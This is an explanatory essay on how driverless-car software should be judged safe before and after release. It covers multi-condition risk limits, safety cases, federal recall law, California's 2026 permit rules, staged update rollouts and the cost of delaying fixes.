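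The benchmark also gives little guidance on hundreds of cars stalling together. The government reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, "AVs collectively will be equivalent to careful and competent". That is reasonable for harms that add up from car to car, but it fails when the cars depend on the same software or the same few remote staff. In San Francisco's power cut, a robotaxi that stopped at a dark signal and waited for confirmation was arguably being careful, but judging each car separately does not show what happens when many cars do the same at once.

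### Several conditions instead of one total

ISO 26262, a standard that carmakers use for electronic systems, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of an injury combined with its severity. Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety by a set of conditions, which they call safety constraints, and a system must meet all of them. One will usually be a limit on total risk, but a very low total cannot make up for breaking another condition. In simplified form, a developer may release a system only if

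Σ pᵢsᵢ ≤ R, and Cⱼ ≤ Lⱼ for every condition j

Here pᵢ is the probability of each kind of harmful event, sᵢ is its severity, and R is the limit on the total. Each Cⱼ is another measure, such as pedestrian injuries per mile, illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses, or the largest number of cars stalled at once, and Lⱼ is its limit. A rule based on the average includes only the limit R.

The other conditions cover harms that a total can hide. Repeatedly passing school buses would count as a recurring pattern even if no pass did any damage. Negligent driving would count too. Tesla's software once rolled through stop signs. Koopman and Widen argue that this feature would be unacceptable even if a study found that it prevented some rear-end collisions, because it automates breaking the law and the car might hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect. They also imagine a system that halves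 road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Roughly 7,000 of the 40,000 people killed on US roads each year are pedestrians, so with such a system 20,000 people would die, 14,000 of them pedestrians.

Some conditions can apply to the whole fleet and would not come from studying one careful driver. For example, Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi might have to avoid a road where another has just got stuck, so that stalled cars don't cluster.

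Koopman and Widen concede that adding release conditions beyond the average crash rate could reduce a system's benefits, possibly even its net safety. If a fleet injured 80% fewer people than human drivers but broke one condition, banning it could do more harm than the fault. A temporary restriction would usually be better. It is also unclear who should set the limits. Koopman and Widen leave this to "stakeholders", who will disagree, and some conditions conflict. A car that stops whenever it is unsure is less likely to hit someone but more likely to block an ambulance. A limit of zero would also be impossible to verify, and human drivers would not meet it. The proposal is a convincing way to keep a good average from being used to excuse other failures, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions to whoever sets the limits.

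### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a company has controlled the hazards of its system. For school buses, the main claim might be that the car stays stopped until the bus has switched off its signals. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the software recognises the lights in low sun, that no other feature can override the stop, and that a remote agent's mistake cannot release the car. The company would give evidence for each claim, such as track tests, simulations or records from the road.

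Writing the argument down can expose assumptions that nobody would otherwise check. If a safety case stated that the feature for clearing the way relied on forecasts of a bus driver's intentions, engineers who changed the forecasting method would have a clear reason to retest the feature. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires companies to track measurements that could reveal a false claim after release, and to correct the system based on what they learn.

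However, the company writes its own safety case, and UL 4600 gives it some latitude in defining what "safe" means. The safety case also can't include claims about a hazard that nobody has imagined, and Cruise employees considered the events of October 2023 unrealistic even after they had happened. Koopman and Widen try to address this by dropping the usual words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. The argument would then have to cover what the car does in conditions it was not designed for, even if nobody can list them all.

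California now requires companies that want to deploy driverless cars to describe their safety case, but not to submit all the evidence behind it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous", and that no single standard for automated driving exists. The department therefore lets companies choose their methods and explain how their evidence supports the argument. A reviewer could notice a missing claim from a description, but would find it much harder to notice a badly designed test.

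### Federal defect law and California's permits

US federal law deals with unsafe automated driving mainly after release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, none of which yet tests how well software drives. If incidents point to a defect, NHTSA can investigate and require a recall. This process can catch any failure, however unusual, because NHTSA only has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk. But the public is exposed to the fault before NHTSA acts, often many times.

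NHTSA wants to add driving tests. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and ways to measure them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the plan had not yet become a formal proposal in September. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance that should cover over-the-air software updates. Standard tests would probably catch familiar failures, such as driving into construction zones, but they would be less useful against unfamiliar ones, particularly if developers knew the tests in advance and tuned their software to pass.

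Congress has not settled the matter either. The SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, written that summer, says a House committee left it out of a large transport bill that does cover automated trucks. The centre thought a law on passenger vehicles unlikely in the current session, which ends in early January 2027, when any bill that has not passed will lapse. If a later law overrides state permits without creating a federal equivalent, it could remove the main US power to restrict a driverless fleet quickly.

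California uses that power through permits. Under rules approved in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles each time, before it can apply to deploy them. To change the operating parameters of an existing permit, it must submit an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. Tests this short can reveal gross incompetence but little else. Waymo's school bus fault led to about one citation every 1.5 million miles, so the chance of a citation in 50,000 miles would have been about 3%.

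The rules for cars already in service are better suited to strange failures. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police have been able since July to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours. Companies must also report cars that become immobilised, which could help the DMV notice when several cars stall at once.

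Some of the rules address correlated failure. When emergency officials close off an area, a company has two minutes to tell its whole fleet to leave or avoid it. Whenever its cars are on the road, it must also have enough informed staff to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. That should discourage companies from staffing only for a normal day, but a car stuck at a dark junction may be unable to leave even if someone answers quickly.

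The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It therefore has options between doing nothing and suspending a whole service. KQED reported that the DMV's November order against Waymo applied only to driverless cars on the state's freeways.

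Two gaps remain. Each car must keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the worst of the Cruise crash came in the seconds after the impact. The permits apply only to automated driving systems, so they do not cover Tesla's FSD.

### Releasing an update in stages

A permit can outlast many software releases, so safety depends heavily on how a company introduces each one. In a staged release, engineers first test the new version in simulation, then install it in a small share of the fleet and gradually in the rest. They decide in advance which results will make them stop the rollout and return to the previous version.

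Simulation can repeat thousands of recorded encounters with school buses overnight without endangering anyone. It is the best stage of testing for catching regressions in situations the developer already knows about. It can't include situations nobody has thought of, and it may leave out the hardware, such as the connection between chips that caused Tesla's false braking in 2021. Test cars with a safety driver can catch some of what simulation misses, but they cover few miles.

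Giving the release to a small share of the fleet exposes it to real streets, but serious crashes are too rare to provide a quick warning. Suppose a fleet drives 15 million miles a month and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo's does, and a new release triples that rate. If crashes are independent, a month's trial would give these results:

| Share of fleet with the new release | Expected injury crashes at the old rate | Expected at the tripled rate | Stop after | Chance of stopping a sound release | Chance of catching the fault |
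|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 crashes | 1% | 19% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6 crashes | 4% | 76% |
| 100% | 10 | 30 | 16 crashes | 5% | Over 99% |

With the release on 5% of the fleet, stopping after two crashes would raise the chance of catching the fault to 44% but would also stop 9% of sound releases. A company that watches only crashes therefore gets most of its evidence about a release after nearly everyone has been exposed to it.

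Counting errors per encounter reveals a problem much faster. Suppose 100 cars have the new release and each meets one stopped school bus every school day, making 500 encounters a week. If the update raises illegal passes from one in 1,000 encounters to one in 50, the expected number rises from 0.5 to 10 a week, and the company should notice within days. But the software can't count a bus it failed to recognise, so the company needs to have people check some of the recordings or get footage from the buses. The trial also has to run during the school term.

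A small trial can also miss a fault that appears only at full scale. In the earlier example, 1,000 robotaxis share 25 remote agents, who each handle one request a minute. If a new release makes cars ask for help at every dark signal, a trial in 20 cars would add only about three requests a minute during a power cut, and the agents would cope. With the release in all 1,000 cars, they would get about 167 requests a minute and could handle only 25. The company could discover this beforehand by sending the agents that many simulated requests.

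Returning to the previous version is often the quickest way to fix a regression, because engineers don't have to find the cause first. But it can't remove an older fault, such as the one behind the Cruise dragging, and it may undo useful fixes that came in the same release.

### The cost of delaying a fix

Developers object that heavy approval for each update would delay safety fixes, which is the RAND model's argument against waiting applied to repairs. Tesla corrected its false braking in 2021 within about two days, and a month's review would have left owners with the fault or without automatic emergency braking. In the UK consultation, some respondents similarly worried that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay deployment and its benefits.

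The objection is strong when a fix is urgent and the review is unlikely to find anything. Suppose a repair would prevent one injury a day and a review takes 30 days, so waiting allows 30 injuries. If one such repair in 100 contains a new fault that would injure 500 people, a perfect review would prevent only five injuries on average. The objection is weaker for a large redesign that repairs nothing urgent, because delaying it allows far fewer injuries. If one redesign in ten had such a fault, a perfect review would prevent 50 injuries on average.

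A company that runs its own fleet can also make waiting less harmful by restricting the cars until the repair is ready. Waymo did this on freeways in May, months before the DMV's order, and after that the delay mainly lost it passengers and revenue. For driverless cars that customers own, California's rules require the cars to stay off public roads until they have the latest safety updates the manufacturer has validated and released, so speed benefits the owner too.

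A sensible rule would therefore let companies impose restrictions at once and release narrow repairs in quick stages, reporting them afterwards, but require approval before a major change or a move into new operating conditions. Deciding which changes are major is difficult. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, probably looked like a routine improvement in prediction. A regulator could ask which claims in the safety case depend on the changed part and require new evidence for each of them. For that release, those claims should have included that the vehicle stays stopped for a school bus.
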